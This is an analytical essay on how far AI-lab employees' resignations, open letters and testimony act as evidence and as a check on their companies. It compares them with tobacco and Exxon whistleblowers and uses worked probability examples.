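In an example with invented numbers, an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a lab has a serious problem it isn't addressing. An employee in a position to know would speak out publicly with probability 0.30 if the problem exists, and with probability 0.05 if it doesn't, because people can be mistaken or hold a grudge. Her warning multiplies the odds by 0.30/0.05, or 6, which raises them to 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

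Silence from one employee is much weaker evidence, multiplying the odds of a problem by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. But if ten employees decide independently and all stay silent, the outsider multiplies the odds by 0.74 ten times, and the probability of a problem falls to about 1%.

Suppose the staff have signed agreements that cut an employee's chance of speaking out to 0.05 if there is a problem and 0.01 if there isn't. Each silence then multiplies the odds of a problem by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The same ten silences lower the probability of a problem only from 20% to about 14%.

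| What the outsider observes | Probability of a problem if staff are free to speak | Probability if agreements restrict them |
|---|---|---|
| One warning, with nothing known about other staff | 60% | 56% |
| Silence from all ten | 1% | 14% |
| One warning and silence from the other nine | 9% | 46% |

The agreements barely reduce how informative a single warning is, but they make warnings rarer, so silence becomes less informative. If the problem exists, the chance that at least one of the ten employees speaks falls from 97% to 40%. If the agreements were so strict that nobody ever spoke, the outsider's estimate of the chance that the problem exists would stay at 20%. A lab that restricts its staff this way therefore can't cite their silence as evidence that it is safe.

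A lone warning is weaker evidence at the lab where people can speak freely. A real problem there should have produced about three warnings, so the nine silences outweigh the one warning, and the probability of a real problem falls below 20%. At the restricted lab, even a real problem would usually produce at most one warning, so outsiders should take a lone critic much more seriously. Both conclusions assume that all ten employees had seen the relevant evidence. If only one of them worked on the test in question, the others' silence means little.

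Fear of retaliation can silence employees as effectively as a contract. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) models an authority that relies on reports it can't verify, while the accused can threaten to retaliate if the authority steps in. Suppose a regulator inspects a company whenever an employee complains, and never otherwise. Each inspection then reveals to the company that someone complained, so the company can threaten in advance to punish the likely source. A later version of the paper, *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, concludes that an authority that responds too readily to reports stops people from making them.

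The regulator does better when its inspections reveal less about whether an employee complained. For example, say employees complain at 10% of companies, and the regulator inspects 60% of those and 20% of the rest. Only a quarter of its inspections then follow a complaint, so an inspected company can't be confident that an employee reported it. This protects employees, but the regulator must leave some genuine complaints without an inspection. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest getting people to complain first and increasing enforcement afterwards.

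### When employees are not independent

The fall to 1% after ten employees stay silent depends on them deciding independently, which colleagues rarely do. They share managers and friends, and may all be waiting for the same tender offer.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that some common cause would keep all employees quiet whatever they had seen, and that otherwise each decides independently, at the rates that apply when they are free to speak. If ten employees stay silent, the probability of a problem then falls to 10%, rather than the 1% it would reach without the common cause. If a hundred stay silent, the probability is almost 20%. Among a hundred people free to speak, someone would almost certainly have raised an alarm, even if only a false one, so complete silence suggests that something is keeping them quiet.

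Outsiders can also give too much weight to agreement among critics. If each warning multiplies the odds by 6, ten independent warnings would multiply them by about 60 million, and no letter with ten signatures deserves that much weight. If nine people signed because they trusted the first, the letter may be little more evidence than one warning. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, argued that a follower who would repeat a leader's opinion whether or not it was true adds no evidence for it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replied that the principle behind this argument doesn't hold in general. A colleague who chose carefully whom to trust, and would have refused to sign a weak letter, does add some evidence.

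An outsider therefore needs to find out how the signatories reached their views. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a forum essay, shows why with an example in which one piece of evidence would put the probability of a claim at 90% and another would put it at 9%. Nobody can calculate the probability given both pieces from those figures alone, because each piece may depend on the other.

Whether people speak up also depends on what they expect others to do. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models an offender who chooses which of several people to harm, if any, and people who then choose whether to report him. When conviction brings a heavy punishment, people are more willing to report if they expect others to report too. But the offender then has a reason not to harm several people at once, so a real victim has less reason to expect another person's support.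 Reports can become almost worthless as evidence, and crime becomes common. In the model, one remedy is to reduce the punishment.

Pei and Strulovici (2020), in *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility*, added the risk of retaliation against witnesses. The same failure occurred when the court combined all the accusations to judge whether the defendant had committed at least one unspecified offence, and punished conviction severely. Staff at a lab often witness one shared problem rather than separate offences, so these results don't transfer directly. But researchers may each expect their colleagues to stay quiet, which gives them a similar reason to stay quiet themselves.

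### Facts and judgements

Factual claims in a warning, such as "the policy required four weeks of testing and the company allowed one", deserve different treatment from judgements, such as "the leadership doesn't take safety seriously".

If an employee says the company cut testing short, other people can ask for the test records, question colleagues and see whether the company denies it. An employee who invents such a claim is likely to be found out, so false claims should be rare. Suppose an employee makes a specific claim like this with probability 0.10 if there is a serious problem and 0.005 if there isn't. The claim then multiplies the odds of a serious problem by 20, raising a 20% probability to 83%, even before anyone has checked it. If the claim is confirmed, outsiders would still have to judge how dangerous it was to cut the testing short.

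A judgement is harder to check than a factual claim, and safety-motivated employees are particularly likely to make alarming judgements. Many of them joined a lab because they already feared advanced AI, so they might say the same thing at a well-run company. If they would voice alarm with probability 0.30 at a lab with a serious problem and 0.15 at one without, their alarm only doubles the odds of a serious problem, raising a 20% probability to 33%. The motive that makes these employees willing to speak also makes their general alarm less informative than the same words from a product manager who had never worried about AI.

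An insider's judgement deserves the most weight when it draws on evidence outsiders can't see. A researcher who has spent a year testing a lab's safeguards knows more about their quality than almost anyone outside. When she estimates the chance that AI will kill everyone, she relies much more on arguments that have been public for years, so her job gives her less of an advantage. In both cases, it also matters how accurate her past predictions were and whether colleagues with the same evidence disagree.

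If an employee can publish the reasons for her warning, readers don't need to trust her as much. *Argument Screens Off Authority* argues that once someone can fully assess an argument, the standing of the person who made it should add little. The public can seldom fully assess a technical argument, so a good warning gives both the evidence and the employee's conclusion, clearly separated. If a confidentiality agreement covers the evidence, outsiders get only the conclusion and can't check it.

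## How tobacco and oil companies were exposed by comparison

AI labs risk exposure because they employ people who care about the danger and may speak about it. Tobacco and oil companies faced this risk too, because they employed people who understood the harm their products did. Some of those employees spoke out, and in tobacco they supplied some of the most damaging evidence against the industry.

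### Three tobacco insiders

At least one tobacco scientist joined the industry hoping to make its product safer. Victor DeNoble, an experimental psychologist, joined Philip Morris in April 1980 to test nicotine substitutes on rats. The company wanted a substitute that would have the same rewarding effect on the brain without harming the heart. In *Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D*, he told a federal court that he took the job because the work might have a "direct, positive impact for society".

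In one of DeNoble's experiments, rats could press two levers, one that did nothing and one that sent nicotine into a vein. They kept pressing the nicotine lever, and pressed it more often when he reduced the dose. They stopped taking nicotine when he gave them a drug that blocks its effects in the brain, but continued when he gave them one that blocks its effects only in the rest of the body. The rats were therefore pressing the lever for nicotine's effect on the brain, which is one sign, though not proof, that a drug is addictive.

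Philip Morris tightly controlled who knew about this work. DeNoble had only three or four people working with him at any time, and for about two years they could not discuss the details with colleagues. Only directors, more senior managers and some executives in New York could get his reports. In late 1982 he presented the research in New York. The only question came from a senior executive, who asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever".

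The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted DeNoble's paper on the experiment, but Philip Morris made him withdraw it in July 1983. Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine* reported that experts thought it would have been the best paper of its kind at the time. The only study managers encouraged him to publish found no change in rats' behaviour when they stopped receiving nicotine, which suggested that nicotine did not cause physical dependence. On 5 April 1984 the company closed his lab and told him to kill the animals. Managers said the work was inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation.

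DeNoble had signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement. In 1986 he broke it by presenting other findings from the lab at two scientific conferences. A Philip Morris lawyer wrote to him after each talk, the second time threatening action over any further breach. DeNoble was frightened and withdrew the lever-pressing paper from the journal a second time. Investigators from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) contacted him in February 1994, and he testified to Congress on 28 April, ten years after the lab closed. According to SourceWatch's *Victor J. DeNoble*, which relies on his own biographical note, Congress released him from the agreement.

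Philip Morris denied that its research had found nicotine addictive or that it had suppressed the results (Los Angeles Times, 1994). A senior vice-president also accused DeNoble of making his findings more dramatic over time (*Scientists Say Nicotine Research Was Suppressed*, Los Angeles Times, 1994). The company's denial about addiction had some basis, since DeNoble had told managers in his own memos that lever-pressing didn't establish it. But he told Congress that the results warranted more research, and Philip Morris had ended the research.

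Merrell Williams had no such hopes of improving cigarettes. He had a doctorate in theatre and was nearly penniless when a Louisville law firm hired him in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merrell Williams Jr. dies at 72; former paralegal fought Big Tobacco* (2013). He sorted documents for the firm's client Brown & Williamson, then the third-largest American cigarette company. Williams, an ailing smoker, was so angry at what he read that he began smuggling papers out. In May 1994 Stanton Glantz, an anti-smoking researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), received a box of 4,000 pages labelled as coming from "Mr. Butts", a cigarette in a comic strip. The documents covered more than thirty years of the company's activities, according to University of California Press' *The Cigarette Papers*.

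Brown & Williamson took Williams to court and sued to remove the papers from UCSF's library. The Independent's *Stealing the Truth* reports that a lawyer who was suing tobacco companies bought Williams a $110,000 house and a $15,000 boat, which made his motives easier to attack. But readers didn't have to trust Williams, because they could read the company's own memos.

Jeffrey Wigand was much more senior. He was Brown & Williamson's vice-president for research from 1988 until the company fired him in 1993, and he signed a confidentiality contract on leaving. According to Frontline, by the end of the summer of 1994 he had helped the FDA obtain thousands of pages of evidence that cigarettes were devices for delivering nicotine. In August 1995 he recorded an interview with CBS's 60 Minutes, but CBS decided not to broadcast it. Although CBS had not signed Wigand's contract, it feared that Brown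 & Williamson would sue it for billions of dollars for tortious interference with the contract.

On 21 November 1995 Brown & Williamson sued Wigand for theft, fraud and breach of contract. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that a Kentucky judge also issued an order to stop him testifying in Mississippi's lawsuit against the industry. Wigand still gave a deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial). CBS broadcast his interview in February 1996, after the Wall Street Journal had published the deposition. By June 1997 Wigand was living on $30,000 a year as a schoolteacher, down from $300,000 at the company, and detectives paid by the industry were following him. A settlement that month freed him from the industry's lawsuits.

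These disclosures had so much effect partly because government lawyers could use them. Mississippi sued the industry on 23 May 1994 to recover health costs, and other states followed. PBS's *Former Vice President, Brown & Williamson Tobacco* calls Wigand's deposition the states' most important evidence from inside the industry. The Ramsey Law Library credits Williams's documents with leading to the $246 billion settlement of 1998, but this probably overstates one paralegal's role. The Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *Key Issues* explains that the courts also forced the companies to hand over documents, and that Minnesota refused to settle unless the public could see them.

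### What Exxon's scientists knew

In July 1977 an Exxon scientist, James Black, briefed the company's management committee on how carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could warm the planet. Exxon started a large research programme the next year and equipped a tanker to measure carbon dioxide in the air and sea. In 1981 another employee, Roger Cohen, warned in a memo of effects that could be "catastrophic, at least for a substantial fraction of the population". Legislators quoted the memo at the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's 2019 hearing, *Examining the Oil Industry's Efforts to Suppress the Truth About Climate Change*.

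In September 2015, the public learned how much Exxon had known about climate change. Reporters at InsideClimate News, a nonprofit news organisation, had spent eight months interviewing former employees and reading internal documents, and had searched archives, including one at the University of Texas at Austin. They found that Exxon had done advanced climate research and then, from the end of the 1980s, helped lead efforts to cast doubt on its own scientists' conclusions. Richard Werthamer, who had supervised the carbon dioxide programme and left Exxon in 1983, was one of the former employees who spoke that month.

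In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes measured how accurate the company's science had been. In 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed papers, they found 16 temperature projections dating from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them and taken the other four from outside research.

For each projection, Supran and his co-authors compared the predicted rate of warming with the rate that followed. They counted the projection as accurate if the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 10 of the 16 passed. But a forecaster who understands the climate perfectly can still guess future emissions wrongly. They therefore also compared warming relative to radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap:

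implied warming = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts of forcing per square metre, so the result is the warming that a doubling would cause. Twelve of the 16 projections passed this test. Some documents gave several projections for different emissions scenarios. When the researchers counted each graph or table only once, 10 of 12 passed the first test and 9 of 12 passed the second. The pass rate ranged from 63% to 83%, depending on the method.

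Exxon's projections averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, almost the same as the 0.19°C average of 18 academic and government models. Supran and colleagues conclude that Exxon knew as much as outside scientists did. The company dismissed the findings, according to Axios' *Exxon's climate research accurately projected global warming, study finds* (2023). Two of the three researchers had given expert help in lawsuits over the industry's conduct, but others can check their calculations against documents in public archives.

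Exxon's public statements were very different from its research. In 2015 its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, claimed that nobody really knew how the climate would differ between carbon dioxide levels of 450 and 600 parts per million, because "the models simply are not that good". In 1982 the company had projected a difference of 1.3°C.

Yet Exxon had published some of its forecasts. Five of the 12 documents containing projections were peer-reviewed papers, the first from 1985, so outsiders could have read them decades before the scandal. They couldn't see the confidential briefings to managers or a 1988 memo that proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science. People needed both the research and the internal documents to see how much the company's public position differed from what its managers had heard.

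Critics dispute how much this proves. Econlib's *Exxon and Climate Change* argues that the 2015 articles left important issues open, including whether Exxon's research had settled the company's own questions about the climate. That is a reasonable objection to treating every early warning as settled knowledge, but it doesn't explain why executives later disparaged models that had performed about as well as anyone's.

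### Comparing the delays

Each delay in the table is counted from the earliest date the insider is known to have had the information or started the relevant job. The table also includes Jacob Coxon's resignation for comparison.

| Case | What insiders knew | First public account | Interval | Means of exposure | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeNoble, Philip Morris | Rats would work for nicotine's effect on the brain (January 1982) | Testimony to Congress, April 1994 | 12 years | Person, after the FDA contacted him | Evidence for Congress and the FDA |
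| Williams, Brown & Williamson's law firm | What the company's files contained (job began in 1988) | Anonymous delivery to UCSF, May 1994 | About 6 years | Documents | A public archive and evidence for lawsuits |
| Wigand, Brown & Williamson | How the company handled nicotine (job began in 1988) | Deposition published in the Wall Street Journal, early 1996 | About 8 years | Person and litigation | Evidence for the states' lawsuits |
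| Exxon's scientists | Fossil fuels would warm the planet (July 1977) | News articles, September 2015 | 38 years | Documents and interviews | A New York investigation, dozens of lawsuits and hearings in Congress |
| Coxon, OpenAI and Anthropic | How the companies were pursuing superintelligence (up to three years' work) | Posts on X, September 2026 | At most 3 years | Public resignation | Wide publicity |

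These intervals depend heavily on where the count starts. DeNoble first spoke publicly about his lab's work in 1986, but he left out the lever-pressing experiment. The tobacco delay would be more than thirty years if counted from the oldest papers Williams copied. For Exxon, 38 years overstates how long former staff kept quiet about misconduct. Werthamer left in 1983, before the company began casting doubt on climate science, so he had no denial campaign to report at the time. Counting from the 1988 memo gives a delay of 27 years.

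The AI figure is small partly because the companies are young. OpenAI was less than eleven years old in October 2026, so even a secret kept since its founding and revealed then would have had a shorter delay than DeNoble's. If a lab hid a dangerous result in 2022 and took as long as Exxon to be found out, the public would learn of it in 2060. Quick objections to known conduct can't show that labs are bad at keeping secrets.

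### What is different about AI labs

All three industries had insiders who understood the danger, so the original claim is wrong. A narrower claim still holds. Mission-founded labs recruit people for their concern about the danger, publish commitments that staff can use to judge the labs, and have faced public objections from staff within months or years rather than decades.

DeNoble hoped for a safer cigarette, so tobacco companies and AI labs differ only in degree in their recruitment of safety-motivated employees. But Philip Morris could close his small lab in an afternoon and keep making cigarettes. An AI lab can't isolate its critics as easily if the people who fear its models also help build them. Anthropic's founders, for example, did central work on OpenAI's products before they left.

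Published commitments also help an AI employee explain what has gone wrong. An OpenAI researcher can compare a release with the company's Preparedness Framework and name the rule she thinks it broke. When DeNoble justified breaking his agreement, he appealed to the ordinary practice of industrial science rather than to a promise Philip Morris had made to the public. In that practice, he said, companies delay publication to protect a product or patent but don't suppress a result merely because they dislike it.

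Objections also spread faster now. DeNoble needed a journal or a hearing, and Wigand needed a newspaper or a network, but Coxon could post his reasons himself. A whistleblower at a cigarette company today would have the same advantage, so it isn't specific to AI labs. Someone who posts can still be sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

Resignations also reveal less in AI than in tobacco and oil because AI companies often say themselves that their technology could cause human extinction. Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco* documents the 1994 testimony of seven tobacco company heads that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. DeNoble's rat experiments and Williams's papers gave the public evidence against that denial. Evan Hubinger, by contrast, could put the chance of extinction from AI above 10% while continuing to work at Anthropic. An outsider who already knew of such warnings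 learned from Coxon's resignation mainly that someone with inside experience found the risk intolerable. That may persuade colleagues and possible recruits, but it gives a court or regulator little to investigate.

AI companies may still hide particular facts, such as a failed safety test or a warning that managers ignored. DeNoble's experience suggests that such facts could take years to come out. A small team, restricted reports and a frightening letter kept his main result out of print for more than a decade, and his 1986 talks did not end that secrecy. He gave his full account after government investigators came to him, and an AI researcher with similar evidence may also need an official who is willing to ask for it.

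## What resignations, letters and disclosures have revealed and changed

Since 2024, employees of AI labs have resigned in public, signed open letters, testified to the Senate and tried to intervene in a lawsuit. Many of these episodes made headlines, but four things better show how well employees act as a check on their labs: what the employee lost by speaking, whether outsiders learned a new fact, how the company responded, and whether anything changed as a result.

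### OpenAI's promise of computing power

The accusation against OpenAI that outsiders could check most easily in 2024 concerned a promise it had made while recruiting. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, to be led by chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and head of alignment Jan Leike. OpenAI wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In the same post, OpenAI invited machine-learning researchers to apply, including those who had never worked on alignment.

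OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said it never received anything close to that amount. Researchers could request extra chips between OpenAI's quarterly budget meetings, but executives routinely refused the team's requests. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas.

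Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back. Sutskever had voted to fire him and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the start.

OpenAI had also left its promise vague. It had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, but according to one source, the team never learned whether that meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, nobody could prove before July 2027 that OpenAI had broken the promise.

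OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but it did reply when five senators wrote to Altman in July 2024. The senators first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour the 20% commitment (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that it would continue to do so over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). He added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not one team. Altman said much the same in a post on X, which NDTV reproduced.

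The original announcement partly supports this reply. OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so it never promised the Superalignment team all the computing power. But it did promise that power for superintelligence alignment, and it said the new team's work was in addition to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. If OpenAI later counted that existing work towards the 20%, it changed the promise.

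Kahn's sources make a strong case that the team got too little computing power. They don't establish that OpenAI as a whole missed its target, since other teams may have used some for the same purpose. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the figures.

### Five departures from OpenAI

William Saunders, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, resigned on 15 February 2024. Marcus writes in *What former employees of OpenAI are worried about* that Saunders went on the record despite economic and legal pressure. Two other former employees had told Marcus privately that OpenAI made promises it didn't keep. Saunders later explained that he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own.

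Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, quit in April and refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, even though he expected to lose his equity for it. He said he had gradually lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that his doubts began before the board crisis, but that the removal of three directors who focused on AGI safety "sort of sealed the deal". He also described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI risks, and said the communications and lobbying teams increasingly influenced what they could publish. He regretted not leaving sooner, though he thought he had probably done some good at OpenAI.

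Sutskever followed in May. He wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial, and he made no complaint. Many people assumed he was worried about safety because he had voted to fire Altman six months earlier, but his farewell contained no evidence of this.

Leike, who left the same week, was much more direct. On 17 May he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Goldman (2024) quotes his closing message to his colleagues, which told them they could bring about the cultural change the company needed. Leike used his exit to encourage people who still had access to the models and meetings to speak up. He joined Anthropic later that month, so leaving OpenAI did not end his career in alignment.

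Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. He wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading lab, nor the world was ready for AGI. Obsolete's *End of an Era* quotes his view that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial. He treated whether they were on track to be ready in time as a separate question.

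Of the five who left, Saunders, Kokotajlo and Leike had lost confidence in how OpenAI was handling safety. Brundage's warning applied to the whole industry, and Sutskever gave none, so the five departures can't all be counted as votes of no confidence in the company.

### What OpenAI lost and how it replied

Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that August that about 30 people there had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 remained. The group seems to have shrunk unusually fast, losing nearly half its members within months, while about a third of OpenAI's hires in SignalFire's data left within two years. However, the two figures cover different periods and kinds of staff, and Kokotajlo's count depends on whose work he considered AGI safety. He said the departures were uncoordinated, with people "sort of individually giving up", and that he could not speak for everyone's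 reasons.

After Leike resigned, OpenAI told the remaining 25 or so members of the Superalignment team that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked him and agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They also argued for closely testing models under development rather than relying on theories about how to control future ones. They did not say whether the team got its chips.

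OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its broader research organisation. That could be an improvement, since someone who works beside the people training a model can influence it earlier. But a separate team has a leader who can ask for chips and resign publicly if the company refuses. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

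OpenAI did this again in October, when it disbanded the AGI Readiness team that Brundage had led and moved its staff to other teams, Fortune (2024) reported. It had created a mission alignment team that September to promote its stated purpose, but eventually transferred that team's seven employees too, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The employees and some of their projects may remain after such changes, but outsiders find it harder to see how much effort a company still puts into the work.

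The most useful change to follow the departures may be the safety and security committee that OpenAI set up less than two weeks after Leike's posts. In August OpenAI added Zico Kolter, who now chairs the committee, to its board, and in September it announced that the committee could delay a model's release over safety concerns. Leike's criticism probably contributed to the committee's creation, but OpenAI was also facing criticism over its exit agreements and a ChatGPT voice that resembled Scarlett Johansson's.

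Some prominent AI researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, thought in 2024 that safety researchers exaggerated the danger of AGI. If that view is right, losing half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff would matter less. But people who hold it can still object if OpenAI recruited researchers with a promise of computing power that it didn't keep.

### Saunders at the Senate

William Saunders made the most specific new disclosure of 2024 when he testified before a Senate subcommittee on 17 September. He said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4 (Saunders 2024, *Written Testimony of William Saunders*). OpenAI's internal records could confirm or refute this claim. The claim also mattered to people with no interest in superintelligence, because a foreign government could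 have used a stolen model.

He also told the senators that OpenAI had repeatedly put releasing products ahead of rigorous testing. He credited the company with pioneering some tests for dangerous abilities, but feared it would miss such abilities in future models. Other insiders had given Fortune an example, saying that OpenAI allowed its staff only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. That doesn't prove the testing was inadequate, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

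Hendrix (2024), in *Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on Oversight of AI*, lists four witnesses, including Saunders and Helen Toner, one of the directors who had fired Altman. Saunders asked for legal protection for whistleblowers, a clear point of contact in government, and independent testing before and after release. Congress did not pass such a law that year. Saunders and Kokotajlo had also supported a California bill, SB 1047, which would have regulated the most powerful models. They wrote to its sponsor that OpenAI's objections "do not seem in good faith". The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it that September.

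### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, three months before Saunders testified, 13 current and former lab employees asked AI companies to let their staff speak more freely. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) argued that employees were among the few people who could hold these companies to account while governments did not. The signatories thought ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate because no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

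Of the 13 signatories, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The only other current employee, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, signed by name. This is what one would expect if OpenAI's staff feared retaliation, though some may have wanted privacy for other reasons.

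The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or take away vested economic benefits because of such criticism.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let current and former staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, as long as staff protected trade secrets.
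4. They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept. The signatories agreed that once an adequate anonymous process existed, employees should use it first, but they wanted staff to remain free to go to the public until then. They did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate or had failed. If each employee decides, a mistaken one could disclose valuable secrets, but a company left to decide could always claim that its own process works.

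Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories offered few details. In press coverage that day, Kokotajlo's only specific complaint was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The signatories could fairly reply that they were protesting against the agreements that stopped them from giving details, but readers still couldn't tell whether those agreements were hiding serious misconduct or very little.

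OpenAI defended its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was important, and pointed to its anonymous hotline. It had already promised in May to change its exit terms, after the news site Vox reported on them, so the June letter can't have caused that promise. Kwon later met part of the first request when he said, in his reply to the senators, that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they bound both sides.

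The letter's influence on Congress is easier to trace. In their July letter to OpenAI, the five senators cited a New York Times article about the signatories' complaints. On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley cited the Right to Warn website in a letter to Altman about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements (Senator Grassley's office, 2024). The signatories gave legislators material for questions that OpenAI had to answer, although they did not win a new law that summer.

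### A brief against the restructuring

On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Such briefs let people outside a lawsuit offer information to the judge. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing it for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission, and OpenAI had countersued, alleging that he was trying to slow down its business for his own benefit. The Decoder reports that the former employees had worked at OpenAI between 2018 and 2024, and that they called its nonprofit structure a critical condition of their involvement.

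One of them, Todor Markov, gave a declaration about how OpenAI had used its mission in hiring. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes him describing the Charter as a smoke screen, "something to attract and retain idealistic talent" that did nothing to restrain the company. Markov also accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of OpenAI's exit agreements. Altman had said in 2024 that he was unaware of the provision that let OpenAI take back vested equity. Documents could show whether he knew about it. It is much harder to prove that the Charter was insincere from the beginning, since OpenAI's founders could have meant it in 2018 and abandoned it later.

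Markov worked at Anthropic by then, so his new employer might gain from OpenAI's troubles. But he said that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. These conflicting financial interests make it hard to dismiss his declaration as self-serving.

At least four of the 12 had also signed the Right to Warn letter: Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright. Counting the two documents' signatories as separate groups of critics would overstate the number of independent witnesses.

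OpenAI replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that it was adopting the same legal form as Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked. It gave a similar answer when former employees and others published an open letter against the restructuring later in April. According to Fortune, the organisers responded that none of the former OpenAI staff who signed that letter worked at Anthropic.

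The judge rejected the former employees' brief because it made factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions before her. In May 2025 OpenAI nevertheless announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business, crediting conversations with civic leaders and the offices of the California and Delaware attorneys general. The attorneys general could have challenged the restructuring, so their pressure is a better explanation than the rejected brief. The former employees may have helped persuade them, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

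### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, published a resignation letter on X on 9 February 2026. He warned that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions, but he named no decision in which Anthropic had failed to do so. Anthropic thanked him for his work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety.

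That week Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, explained in a New York Times essay that she had resigned over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit that information. OpenAI had promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig expected the company to keep that promise at first but feared that the need for revenue would gradually weaken its commitment.

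Hitzig's essay revealed little about OpenAI's conduct, because the company's introduction of advertisements was already public. It is still a more useful warning than Sharma's letter, because she named a decision and predicted how it would go wrong. Outsiders can check over the following years whether OpenAI keeps advertising out of its answers, while Sharma gave them nothing comparable to check. Neither resignation visibly changed company policy.

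### What a letter shows when management endorses it

In July 2026, employees of several leading labs published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 people signed, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They called for tools that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

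This was about a hundred times as many signatures as Right to Warn had received, but each was weaker evidence that the signatory thought development was too fast, because employees take less risk when they sign with the company's approval than when they sign against its wishes. To use invented numbers, suppose that 30% of the employees who think development is too fast would sign a letter their managers disapproved of, along with 2% of everyone else. A signature would then multiply the odds that the signatory is worried by 15. If managers endorsed the letter, and 60% of the worried employees and 30% of the others signed, a signature would only double the odds.

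The letter could still matter to staff. Each signatory learned that more than a thousand others were willing to say the same thing, which makes it easier to object later. Managers who have endorsed the letter will also find it awkward to punish someone for repeating it. But the letter can't show what most employees at these companies thought. Even if every signatory had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about a quarter of the staff it had by September.

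Endorsing the letter required little of management, because the signatories wanted companies to have the means to slow down, and a company can support that without slowing down itself. Each lab would also benefit if its rivals had to slow down too. A company's later actions are better evidence of its intentions. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model at the time. It may have added safeguards that justified the training, but endorsing the letter had not committed it to stop.

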